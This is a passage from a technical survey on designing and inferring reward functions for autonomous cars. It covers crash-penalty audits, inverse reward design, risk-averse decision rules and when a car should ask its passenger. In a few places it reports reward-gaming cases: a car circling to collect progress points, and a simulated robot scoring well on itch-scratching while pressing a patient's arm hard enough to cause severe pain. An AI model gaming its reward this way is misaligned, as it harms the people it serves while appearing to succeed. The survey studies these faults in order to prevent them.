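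*StyleDrive* accepts a time to collision of 1.2 seconds for a conservative driver, 1.0 for a normal one and 0.8 for an aggressive one, though it uses these thresholds to score driving rather than to control the car. Suppose a car is closing on a slower vehicle at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Braking to match the slower vehicle's speed uses up 6.25 metres of the gap. At 1.2 seconds the gap is 12 metres, so the car has 0.58 seconds to start braking, while at 0.8 seconds the gap is 8 metres and it has 0.18 seconds.

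Hao and colleagues argue that people differ in how much risk they accept, so a single threshold marks down driving that an assertive person considers normal. Following distance is also a large part of what makes driving feel brisk or timid. Wang and colleagues add that their upper bounds and expert review keep the rewards within reason, and that their car hardly changed its style when they fixed the weights. In that version, a request could change only the thresholds for time to collision and comfort:

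| | Conservative request | Aggressive request |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, weights vary | 237.06 | 281.56 |
| Efficiency, weights fixed | 246.80 | 253.10 |
| Driving score, weights vary | 82.72 | 79.50 |
| Driving score, weights fixed | 81.48 | 82.19 |

This comparison supports changing the weights but gives little reason to change the safety threshold, since looser thresholds alone raised efficiency by only 2.6%. Wang and colleagues did not test the most useful combination, in which a request changes the weights on efficiency and comfort while the threshold and weight for safety stay fixed.

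The simulated taxi built by Braoui and colleagues is closer to that arrangement. Its fast and comfort modes share a safety term, which penalises any time to collision below 2 seconds. The modes still differed a good deal, with an average time gap to the vehicle in front of 3.0 seconds in fast mode and 6.4 in comfort mode, and neither caused a collision in 25 runs. The drawback was that fast mode was only 2.5% faster on average, although the road had a single lane in each direction and the taxi could not overtake.

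Surmann and colleagues, like Mo and colleagues, keep the penalty for collisions out of the user's control, but a large enough reward for speed or aggressiveness can still make a risky manoeuvre score best. A hard lower limit on time to collision, like the limit suggested earlier for motion sickness, would rule such manoeuvres out. Passengers could then ask for a faster ride or a shorter gap as long as the car stayed above that limit. The limit would also protect people outside the car, who had no part in the request.

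## Treating the engineer's objective as evidence

A passenger's request usually adjusts an objective that engineers have already written. The engineers choose the features, set the default weights and decide which limits a request can't change. These choices are guesses about what people want, and they can be wrong. Researchers use the term "proxy reward" for the reward function an engineer writes, to distinguish it from what the engineer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so any proxy is an approximation.

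### Eight checks on 19 papers

Knox and colleagues examined these guesses in 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and include every one the researchers could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of them, they also tried to establish every detail of the reward function, mostly by writing to its designers. They applied eight checks:

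| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does it reward outcomes, or hints about how to drive? | A penalty for every lane change |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | A trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it tolerate only as much risk as people would? | Driving scores well despite a crash every kilometre |
| Can a car exploit it? | Driving in circles to collect points for progress |
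| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No term for the passenger's comfort |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | A collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car |
| Did engineers tune it to suit one learning program? | Changing the weights until the trained car drives acceptably |
| Does the paper describe the task in full? | No mention of the length of a time step |

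A failure in the top half of the table means the reward function is faulty, while one in the bottom half is a warning sign.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward functions that included hints about how to drive. These encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or overtake, or discouraged them from changing lanes. Such hints, known as reward shaping, speed up learning, but a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight discussed Ng and colleagues' method for adding hints without changing which policy is best, or any similar guarantee. One team that trained a car for a racing game acknowledged that the car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

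Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team wrote a weighted sum of features, trained a car with it, and changed the weights or features until the car drove satisfactorily. Weights chosen this way suit the learning program, length of training and roads used in the test, and it is unknown how they will work elsewhere.

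Even a simple outcome like progress is hard to put into a formula. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance it covers, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second taxi, and most commuters presumably would too.

### How many crashes a reward function tolerates

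Knox and colleagues estimated how nine of the reward functions would score three trips, in which the car arrives safely, crashes halfway or stays parked. Seven of the nine scored crashing above staying parked. The function published with the CARLA driving simulator, for instance, gives one point per metre of progress but takes off only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, arriving safely scores about 1,003, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. One of the seven came from the racing game, where a crash harms nobody.

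For the two functions that ranked the trips correctly, the researchers calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, and $G$ is the score of a trip, the break-even point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

One of these functions, for crossing junctions, gave 1 point for getting across and took off 10 for a crash and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. A successful crossing scored about 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit −1. The break-even $p$ is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83, which means about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing was about 20 metres long, so a car could crash every 110 metres and still score as well as one that never moved. Under the other function, the break-even rate was one crash every 1.02 kilometres.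 The researchers roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds crash.

Low crash penalties can help a car learn. If a car crashes constantly early in training, a large penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. If engineers never raise it, the objective keeps a penalty chosen for early training, which could be mistaken for a measure of how much people mind a crash.

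### Newer reward functions

This research is several years old, but later reviews found some of the same habits. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they covered added the reward terms together. Nine left out comfort, which in effect assumes that passengers don't care how rough the ride is. None adjusted the reward function to the driving context, such as the weather. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists distance from the lane centre among the most common terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining such a term with safety rewards can teach a car to trail slowly behind other vehicles, but accepts hints as useful until someone finds a better way to train.

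One alternative is to use fewer reward terms. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) mainly rewards the share of the route completed, and infractions either end the drive or scale down the reward. Its method became the best learned planner on the nuPlan benchmark, so a car can learn to drive well without many reward terms. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies a reward for progress by other factors, though one of these is still the car's position in its lane. Its comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so discomfort can reduce the reward by at most half.

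The crash test still exposes problems in newer work. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated driver gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision. A driver that crashes and stops scores −0.75, correctly less than the 0 for staying put. But drivers in this simulator can continue after a crash, and one that hits another car and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is more than it would get for staying put. This scoring may be acceptable for simulated traffic, but it would poorly describe what passengers want.

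Engineers can now check for some of these faults before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a verification program to search for counterexamples, such as a case where other rewards make up for the penalty for unsafe driving. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how closely a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of trips. When there are no ties, their coefficient is

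$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of trips that the person and the function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, the coefficient raised the rate at which they chose reward functions that worked well by 41%, on a simple problem unrelated to driving. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends its use from tuning reward functions to learning them.

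A reward function can have a high coefficient and still be seriously wrong. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is better than staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that risk disagrees with the function about only one of the six pairs that these four options form, so the coefficient is still fairly high, at 0.67. It counts every disagreement equally, however much the person cares about it.

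### From proxy to posterior

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward its engineer wrote, called the proxy reward, as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. The method assumes that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in the situations the engineer had in mind, judged by the intended reward, the more likely the engineer is to write it. A car using this method would therefore learn what the engineer wanted on the test roads but stay unsure about roads that differ from them.

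Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the proxy, $w$ a candidate for the true weights, and $\tilde M$ the test situations. The software first works out how a car following the proxy would drive in $\tilde M$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the exponential model from inverse reinforcement learning to predict the car's trajectories. Averaging the features over those trajectories gives $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$. If $w$ were the true weights, this behaviour would be worth $w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$, and the likelihood rises exponentially with that value:

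$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{e^{\,\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\,\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(w')}\,dw'$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\,\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

The proxy affects the likelihood only through the behaviour it produces on the test roads, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there are equally good evidence for the same intentions, even if their weights are very different.

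The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ is hard to compute because it covers every proxy $w'$ the engineer could have written, and the software has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how the car would drive. The software can't ignore the term, because its value differs from one candidate $w$ to the next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a finite sample of proxies. The other replaces the term with the normaliser from inverse reinforcement learning, which is like pretending that the engineer gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces.

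### From lava to a flooded street

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the method with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. Her proxy objective therefore contains no penalty for lava, and a robot that follows it literally may walk through lava.

The lava feature is zero in every test situation, whichever proxy Alice might have written, so the formula multiplies the weight on lava by zero in the numerator and throughout $\tilde Z(w)$. The weight therefore has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weight on lava as independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior, and the robot learns nothing about how Alice feels about lava, although it does learn how she feels about grass.

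A car could have the same problem with standing water. Suppose an engineer tests it in dry weather on a route where a cobbled shortcut saves two minutes and adds four units of roughness. A minute is worth 4, but the software doesn't know whether the engineer wants a unit of roughness to cost 1 or 3. It considers both equally likely. Half the proxies that the engineer might have written would send the car over the cobbles, and the other half would keep it on the main road. The actual proxy keeps it on the main road. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the calculation is:

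| | Roughness costs 1 | Roughness costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the cobbles | +4 | −4 |
| True value of the main road | 0 | 0 |
| Numerator of the likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Normalising term | 4.19 | 0.57 |
| Posterior probability | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The numerator is the same in both columns, so all of the software's evidence about roughness comes from the normalising term. An engineer who cared little about roughness would probably have written a proxy that made the car take the shortcut.

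Later the car comes to a smooth shortcut covered in standing water, which would also save two minutes. The proxy gives water a weight of zero, so the shortcut scores +8 if the proxy is taken literally. Suppose the prior gave equal probabilities to a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 20 for driving through water. The dry tests leave those probabilities unchanged, so the expected value of the shortcut is 8 − 10 = −2 and the car stays on the main road.

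This outcome depends on the prior. If water had been equally likely to be good or bad under the prior, its average weight would have been zero, and a planner that maximises expected value would have driven into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The engineer had in mind a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot had to cross one that was 5% lava. In the hardest versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements that varied with the terrain. The researchers fitted one proxy to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, with rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot that treated this proxy as evidence entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the one that took it literally. Both robots did worse when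 a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot faced a harder inference, because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

In another version, two sensors agreed about every square on the engineer's map but disagreed about lava, which one of them registered as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. A car would face a similar problem if its map and camera gave the same speed limit on every test road but different limits at some roadworks. These experiments used no real engineers, so they can't show whether engineers make the kinds of errors the model assumes.

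### Showing the engineer new situations

Engineers usually revise a reward function after they come across a situation where it fails, which may happen only once the car is on the road. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the posterior to look for such situations in advance. The engineer writes a proxy, and the software updates its probabilities and proposes a new driving situation. The engineer then writes a proxy that works there too, and the cycle repeats. The software chooses the situation $M$ that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most:

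$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\,[\,H(w \mid \text{the engineer's next proxy, written for } M)\,]$$

Bıyık and colleagues used the same principle to choose which clips to show a passenger, but here the engineer answers with a whole reward function instead of picking one of two clips. The engineer can write one proxy for all the situations so far, or a separate one for each. Writing separate proxies is less work, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had found.

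In He and Dragan's simulation, a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function had six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. There were about 274,000 possible layouts for development and 91,000 for the final test. The software took about four minutes to compare 64 layouts for each proposal.

The researchers first tested their method on simulated engineers with known true weights, starting from six different layouts. It led to better driving than proposing layouts at random or those with the closest obstacles. It also did better than following the engineer's latest proxy literally (p < 0.05). Some of the most useful layouts looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with only two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash. The test favoured the method in that the simulated engineers'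 errors followed the formula the software used to interpret them, but the engineers made more errors than the software assumed.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then tried the system. They produced 36 reward functions, 12 with each way of choosing layouts. Nobody knew the true weights this time, so He and Dragan counted failures on seven tests for problems such as speeding, harsh control, collisions and leaving the road. Reward functions from the information-based method failed the fewest tests on average.

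The study covered only twelve designs per method, and almost everyone would agree with most of the seven tests, so it is better evidence that the method finds mistakes than that it can determine how gentle a ride should be. But the method also exposed subtler problems by proposing several layouts in which the car narrowly missed something without failing any test. A search for test failures, which He and Dragan say is common in industry, would not have found these near misses.

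*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines active questioning with cautious planning. The software shows a person several reward functions and asks which one works best in each of a batch of environments. It avoids actions whose rewards are still uncertain. On a 12-by-12 grid with simulated answers, an earlier method that used a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the exact reward function. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features.

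The robot was sometimes so cautious that it stayed in safe squares and ignored its goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success." The method also needs a separate answer for every environment in a batch. When Liampas tried using one answer for the whole batch, the software never settled on a reward function.

### When the model of the engineer is wrong

Inverse reward design assumes that engineers choose objectives nearly optimally and that their errors are random. Trial and error partly supports this, since engineers keep changing the objective's weights until they like the result. But they are judging how one partly trained program drives, whereas the method assumes that they foresaw how a competent planner would drive with the same weights. If the car was gentle only because it had not yet learned to drive faster, software that assumes a competent planner will give the wrong answer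 about what the engineer approved of.

Engineers may also have false beliefs about the car. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that, in some cases, no reward function that seems adequate to the person will produce the behaviour they expect, because the robot's abilities or surroundings differ from what they believe. An engineer who overestimates the car's brakes, for example, might reason correctly from that belief and still write a reward function that produces unexpected behaviour. The remedy then is to correct the belief, because a better estimate of the reward function's weights wouldn't help.

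The software also needs accurate information about which situations the engineer considered. Suppose it wrongly assumes that the tests included the flooded shortcut. It then treats a proxy that sends the car through the water as a deliberate choice, and lowers the probability that water is undesirable from one half to about one in 400. The opposite mistake makes the car too cautious, because the software treats a considered decision as an oversight. A company can log its simulator runs, but engineers may also have considered situations they never ran.

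The car must also make an assumption about which other proxies the engineer could have written. In the cobbled-street example, the car learned that the engineer minded roughness only because half the possible proxies would have led it to take the shortcut. If the planner had been unable to enter side streets, every proxy would have kept the car on the main road, and it could have learned nothing about roughness from the engineer's choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies the general problem of software being wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for the true reward among the options the software thinks they had, and the software updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Such mistakes usually do harm, although some kinds provably make no difference on average.

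### When no candidate is right

All these methods can choose only among the reward functions they are given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method will not work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward function. For example, a prior over weighted sums of speed and sickness does not include the reward function of Zoey, the simulated passenger with a sickness threshold.

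Uncertainty about the weights doesn't protect against this problem. Suppose that during a test drive the engineer steers the car away from a smooth shortcut that would save two minutes, because it passes a school. The software has weights only for time and roughness. Under both candidates from the cobbled-street example, the shortcut scores 8 and the main road 0, so the engineer's choice has a probability of only 0.018. Because this probability is the same for both, Bayes' rule leaves the candidates' own probabilities at 0.12 and 0.88, even though neither candidate explains the choice well.

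The software can even become more confident in a wrong explanation, such as treating concern for schoolchildren as a dislike of bumps. If the school street had a few cobbles that added one unit of roughness, the probability that the penalty for roughness is 3 would rise from 0.88 to 0.95.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) therefore has the robot estimate how well any of its candidates explains what a person did, and learn less when none explains it well. On the smooth school street, the best explanation is that the engineer chose at random, so the software would learn almost nothing from the choice. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the same idea, found that robots using it learned significantly fewer wrong lessons from corrections that their features couldn't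 explain, and still learned as well as before from the rest.

A car that learns less still lacks the missing feature. He and Dragan let the engineer add a feature at any time, and the software then recalculates its probabilities using all the earlier proxies, but the engineer has to notice that something is missing. Liampas's robot adapted to "unknown" features only because its reward function already had terms for them, which had been left at zero in earlier batches. A car whose reward function has no term for schools could not adapt to them this way.

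Some recent work relies less on having the right candidate rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans against every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, so engineers don't have to list them. They must still choose the correlation, which the method defines over the behaviour of a reference policy. If that policy never encounters a flood, the correlation gives no information about how people feel about floods. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains driving policies under weights drawn at random from set ranges. Engineers therefore don't have to commit to one set of weights, but every draw uses the same list of features.

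Language models can now write reward functions, and might include features that engineers miss. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems on simulated robots. Most of the reward functions were still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights instead of making large structural changes. High scores also didn't guarantee good behaviour. Nine walking or crawling policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward function, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

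## Choosing an action while the preference is unknown

Recorded drives, comparisons, requests and engineers' objectives all leave a car with a posterior over possible reward functions, but the car has to pick one trajectory. Several reasonable rules for picking it lead to different choices, even in the slow lorry example.

### Rules for choosing

Let $R(a;w)$ be the score of action $a$ for a passenger with reward weights $w$, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of those weights. The usual rule is to maximise expected reward:

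$$\max_a \sum_w P(w)\,R(a;w)$$

A car behind a lorry estimates a 70% chance that its passenger is in a hurry and a 30% chance that the passenger is calm. Overtaking is worth +10 to a hurried passenger and −20 to a calm one, while staying behind is worth 0 to both. The expected value of overtaking is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so a car that maximises expected value overtakes, despite the 30% chance that the passenger will hate it.

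A more cautious rule looks only at the worst case for each action:

$$\max_a \min_w R(a;w)$$

The worst case is −20 for overtaking and 0 for staying, so the car stays. Because this rule ignores probabilities, a very unlikely preference can determine the choice. Suppose the software also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the passenger is about to miss a flight, in which case staying is worth −50 and overtaking is worth 0. The worst case is now −50 for staying and still −20 for overtaking, so the car overtakes.

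Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, minimise the largest possible regret instead, comparing each action with the best one for the same passenger:

$$\min_a \max_w \Big[\max_b R(b;w) - R(a;w)\Big]$$

Staying costs a hurried passenger 10 and overtaking costs a calm one 20, so the car stays. It then has a guarantee that, whichever type the passenger is, no other choice would have been more than 10 better. Regan and Boutilier consider this less conservative than the worst-case rule, because an action loses nothing on account of a passenger whom no action could have pleased. But the rule also ignores probabilities, and the imaginary flight would make this car overtake too. (Their software may also choose at random. Overtaking one time in three would cut the maximum expected regret to 6.7, though few passengers would want their car to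 toss a coin.)

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, keep the probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes. They use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. If $1-\alpha$ is the share of outcomes to average, the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(a) = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_w P(w)\,\max\big(0,\ \sigma - R(a;w)\big)\Big)$$

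where $\sigma$ acts as the cutoff between the bad outcomes and the rest. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes of overtaking consists of the calm passenger's 30% and another 20% from the hurried passenger. It averages −8, so the car stays. Overtaking comes out ahead only if the average covers more than the worst 90% of outcomes, which makes it nearly the same as the plain expected value.

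Brown and colleagues then maximise a mixture of $\lambda$ parts expected reward and $1-\lambda$ parts conditional value at risk. They tested this on a simulated factory where neglecting a machine usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. With $\lambda$ at 1, the software never replaced any parts. With lower values it replaced some, which slightly reduced expected reward but made losses in the worst cases much smaller. In the lorry example, if risk is measured over the worst tenth of cases, the car overtakes only when $\lambda$ is above 0.95. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, and people differ in how much risk of a bad ride they will accept, so the right value is one more preference that the car doesn't know.

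Hard limits, like the minimum time to collision suggested earlier, take certain matters out of the trade-off and let preferences decide among the trajectories that remain:

$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_w P(w)\,R(a;w), \qquad A = \{a : \text{time to collision} \ge 2\text{ seconds}\}$$

If the opposite lane is clear, both staying and overtaking are in $A$, and the car overtakes, as it would have without the limit. Limits therefore suit things that shouldn't vary between passengers, but they don't resolve the uncertainty about what the passenger prefers.

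Sometimes a better option makes the choice of rule unimportant. Waiting for a long gap and then overtaking is worth 10 to the hurried passenger and 0 to the calm one. Each passenger likes it as much as their favourite of the other two options, so none of these rules ranks anything above it. It makes sense for a planner to look for such an option first, though there may not be one on a road with steady oncoming traffic.

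### Units and zero points

The expected-reward rule adds up the scores of different possible passengers, but behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of those scores. If we double the calm passenger's scores, overtaking is worth 7 − 12 = −5 and the car stays. Any multiplier above 1.17 is enough to reverse the original decision.

The other rules have similar problems. The last column below uses overtaking as the zero point for both passengers, so staying is worth −10 to the hurried one and +20 to the calm one.

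| Rule | Original scores | Calm scores doubled | Calm scores divided by ten | Overtaking scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | Overtake | Stay | Overtake | Overtake |
| Best worst case | Stay | Stay | Stay | Overtake |
| Least maximum regret | Stay | Stay | Overtake | Stay |
| Average of worst tenth | Stay | Stay | Stay | Overtake |

None of these changes affects what either passenger would choose, yet each rule gives a different answer in at least one column.

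Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced the zero-point problem when they had their robot plan for the worst case among possible intended rewards. They tried measuring rewards relative to the robot's starting position, the average features of its behaviour on the engineer's own map, and the other routes it could have taken. The average from the engineer's map worked best, which they attribute to that map's similarity to the test maps. The reference point also mattered in a grid experiment by Brown and colleagues, where the software had seen one demonstration that kept to white squares and avoided red ones. When the software planned only to improve its worst total scores, it took a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. It kept off the red squares when it planned only to reduce its worst shortfalls relative to the demonstrator.

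A natural way to fix the scale is to pick a unit that every passenger understands. Here is the value of overtaking, compared with staying, in several units:

| Unit | Hurried passenger | Calm passenger | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Minutes | +1.67 | −5 | −0.33 |
| Units of roughness | +5 | −2.5 | +2.75 |
| Gap between best and worst option | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

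Counting in minutes assumes that a minute matters equally to both passengers, even though one of them is in a hurry, and counting in roughness assumes that both mind a jolt equally. Choosing either unit therefore means assuming how the two passengers' preferences compare, which the unit was supposed to help determine.

The last row relies on no such claim about minutes or jolts. It comes from a family of methods that rescale each utility function until some measure of its spread, such as the range or the variance, is the same for all. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines these methods, mainly for uncertainty between moral theories. With only two options, they all select the one that the more probable passenger prefers, however much the other passenger stands to lose.

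Rescaling each decision separately can also make a car's choices circular. Suppose three types of passenger are equally probable. One ranks the motorway first, then the ring road, then the town centre. Another ranks the ring road first, then the centre, then the motorway. The third ranks the centre first, then the motorway, then the ring road. In any choice between two of these routes, two of the three types agree, so the car would pick the motorway over the ring road, the ring road over the centre, and the centre over the motorway.

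The paper favours setting the scale once, across all the decisions a person might face. This avoids the circles and lets some decisions matter more to one passenger than to another. But it requires a list of possible decisions and their probabilities, and extreme cases can distort the result. For example, the approval of Zoey, a simulated passenger, falls so low when she gets sick that matching her range to other people's would shrink her liking for speed almost to nothing. The paper tentatively favours matching variance instead, which depends less on the extremes. But equal variance gives someone who hardly cares how the car drives as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

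*MORAL* (2022), a method for combining several learned reward functions, divides each function by the total reward its best policy earns. This is quick to compute, but as written it fails in the lorry example. The calm passenger's best option is to stay, which scores 0, so the software would have to divide by zero.

### Caution without a neutral default

Doing nothing until it knows more is safe for an uncertain robot in many simulations, but it can be dangerous for a car in traffic. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score the starting position as zero, their robot tries to stay there if it is very unsure about the reward, and on a map of grass and lava nothing bad happens to it. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because there is traffic behind, and crawling encourages other drivers to make risky manoeuvres to get past. Brown and colleagues mention the possibility of a car so cautious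 that it never merges onto a busy highway.

Doing nothing may not be what the passenger wants, even when it is safe. Staying looks neutral in the lorry table because it scores 0 for both passengers, but a hurried passenger who expected an open road would count the three lost minutes as a loss of 18. The cautious choice also depends on which mistake the software is designed to avoid. Staying behind the lorry avoids frightening the passenger, while overtaking avoids making them late. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things along with unfamiliar bad ones.

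A better reason to stay behind the lorry is that the car can still overtake later, but can't easily undo an overtake halfway through. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) analyses a choice between two rewards, one of unknown value that the decision maker can estimate from noisy observations. Delay is often the best policy when the two are hard to tell apart and waiting loses little. Half a minute behind the lorry lowers the hurried passenger's score by 3 points and the calm one's by 2. That loss is worth accepting to find out which of them is in the car, but waiting is pointless if the car learns nothing in the meantime.

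### What an answer is worth

The most direct way to learn something is to ask. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the standard definition of what a perfect answer is worth, which compares choosing after learning the truth with choosing now:

$$\sum_w P(w)\max_a R(a;w)\ -\ \max_a \sum_w P(w)\,R(a;w)$$

With a perfect answer, the car would overtake for a hurried passenger, scoring 10, and stay behind for a calm one, scoring 0, for an average of 7. Without an answer, its best choice averages 1. The answer is therefore worth 6 points, and the car should ask if the question lowers the passenger's score by less than that. The hurried passenger would give up 6 points to save one minute.

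Real answers can be wrong, because the passenger misunderstands the question or the car mishears the reply. The value of a question whose answer is unreliable is

$$\sum_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer})\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\mid\text{answer}\big]\ -\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\big]$$

The question is worth 4.7 if 10% of answers are wrong, and nothing if 46% are wrong. Showing the passenger two clips, one of overtaking at once and one of staying behind, would be worth 3.4 under the noisy-rational choice model with $\alpha = 0.1$.

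Asking a second time adds less than the first. After a 90% reliable answer of "I'm in a hurry", even a perfect second answer would add only 0.9, and after "I'd like a calm ride" it would add 2.1. A car that asked whenever it was slightly unsure would soon bother the passenger more than the answers helped.

An answer is valuable only if it could change what the car does. If a long gap is sure to come, waiting for it is already worth 7 on average, and asking would add nothing, even though the software is as unsure about the passenger as before. The value of an answer also depends on how the scores are scaled. A perfect answer is worth 7 if we double the calm passenger's scores and only 0.6 if we divide them by ten.

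Whether the car should ask also depends on its decision rule. A car that plans for the worst case would never ask about the lorry, because the worst answer is that the passenger is calm, in which case it would stay and earn 0, as it would without asking. A car that minimises regret has much more reason to ask, because a perfect answer cuts its maximum regret from 10 to 0. Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose questions, and report finding nearly optimal policies while leaving much of the reward function unspecified.

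### Robots that decide whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to assistants that take spoken or written requests. A language model proposes what the user might mean, simulates how such a user would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's action. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

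Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider users who can correct the assistant after it acts. When a later correction loses little value, asking first often adds nothing. For example, the car might stay behind the lorry, and a hurried passenger might soon tell it to overtake. If the delay loses 1 point, staying is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and a perfect answer beforehand would add only 0.7. This relies on the passenger speaking up, and it works much better for staying than for overtaking, because a passenger may object to overtaking only once the car is alongside the lorry.

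They found that general-purpose reasoning models were worse at judging whether a question would help, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. A car that used such a model to decide whether to ask a question might therefore rarely ask one.

A simpler approach is to ask whenever uncertainty is high. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that asks when

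$$H > C(t)\,\log n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its beliefs about what the person is making, $n$ is the number of plausible dishes, and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting. The cost jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which prevents a string of questions. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, which drew on 30 recipes, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per session, and its mistakes fell from 4.90 per session to 4.10 or 3.12, depending on the language model.

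This rule ignores the stakes. A 70–30 split has the same entropy whether the car is unsure about overtaking or about the volume of its indicator sound. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score for robots that can ask questions, and this score also ignores the stakes. It divides the share of correct actions by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.5. That may be sensible for fetching kitchen utensils, but it would be a poor way to judge a car, because some of its mistakes matter much more than others.

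### Questions in simulated motorway traffic

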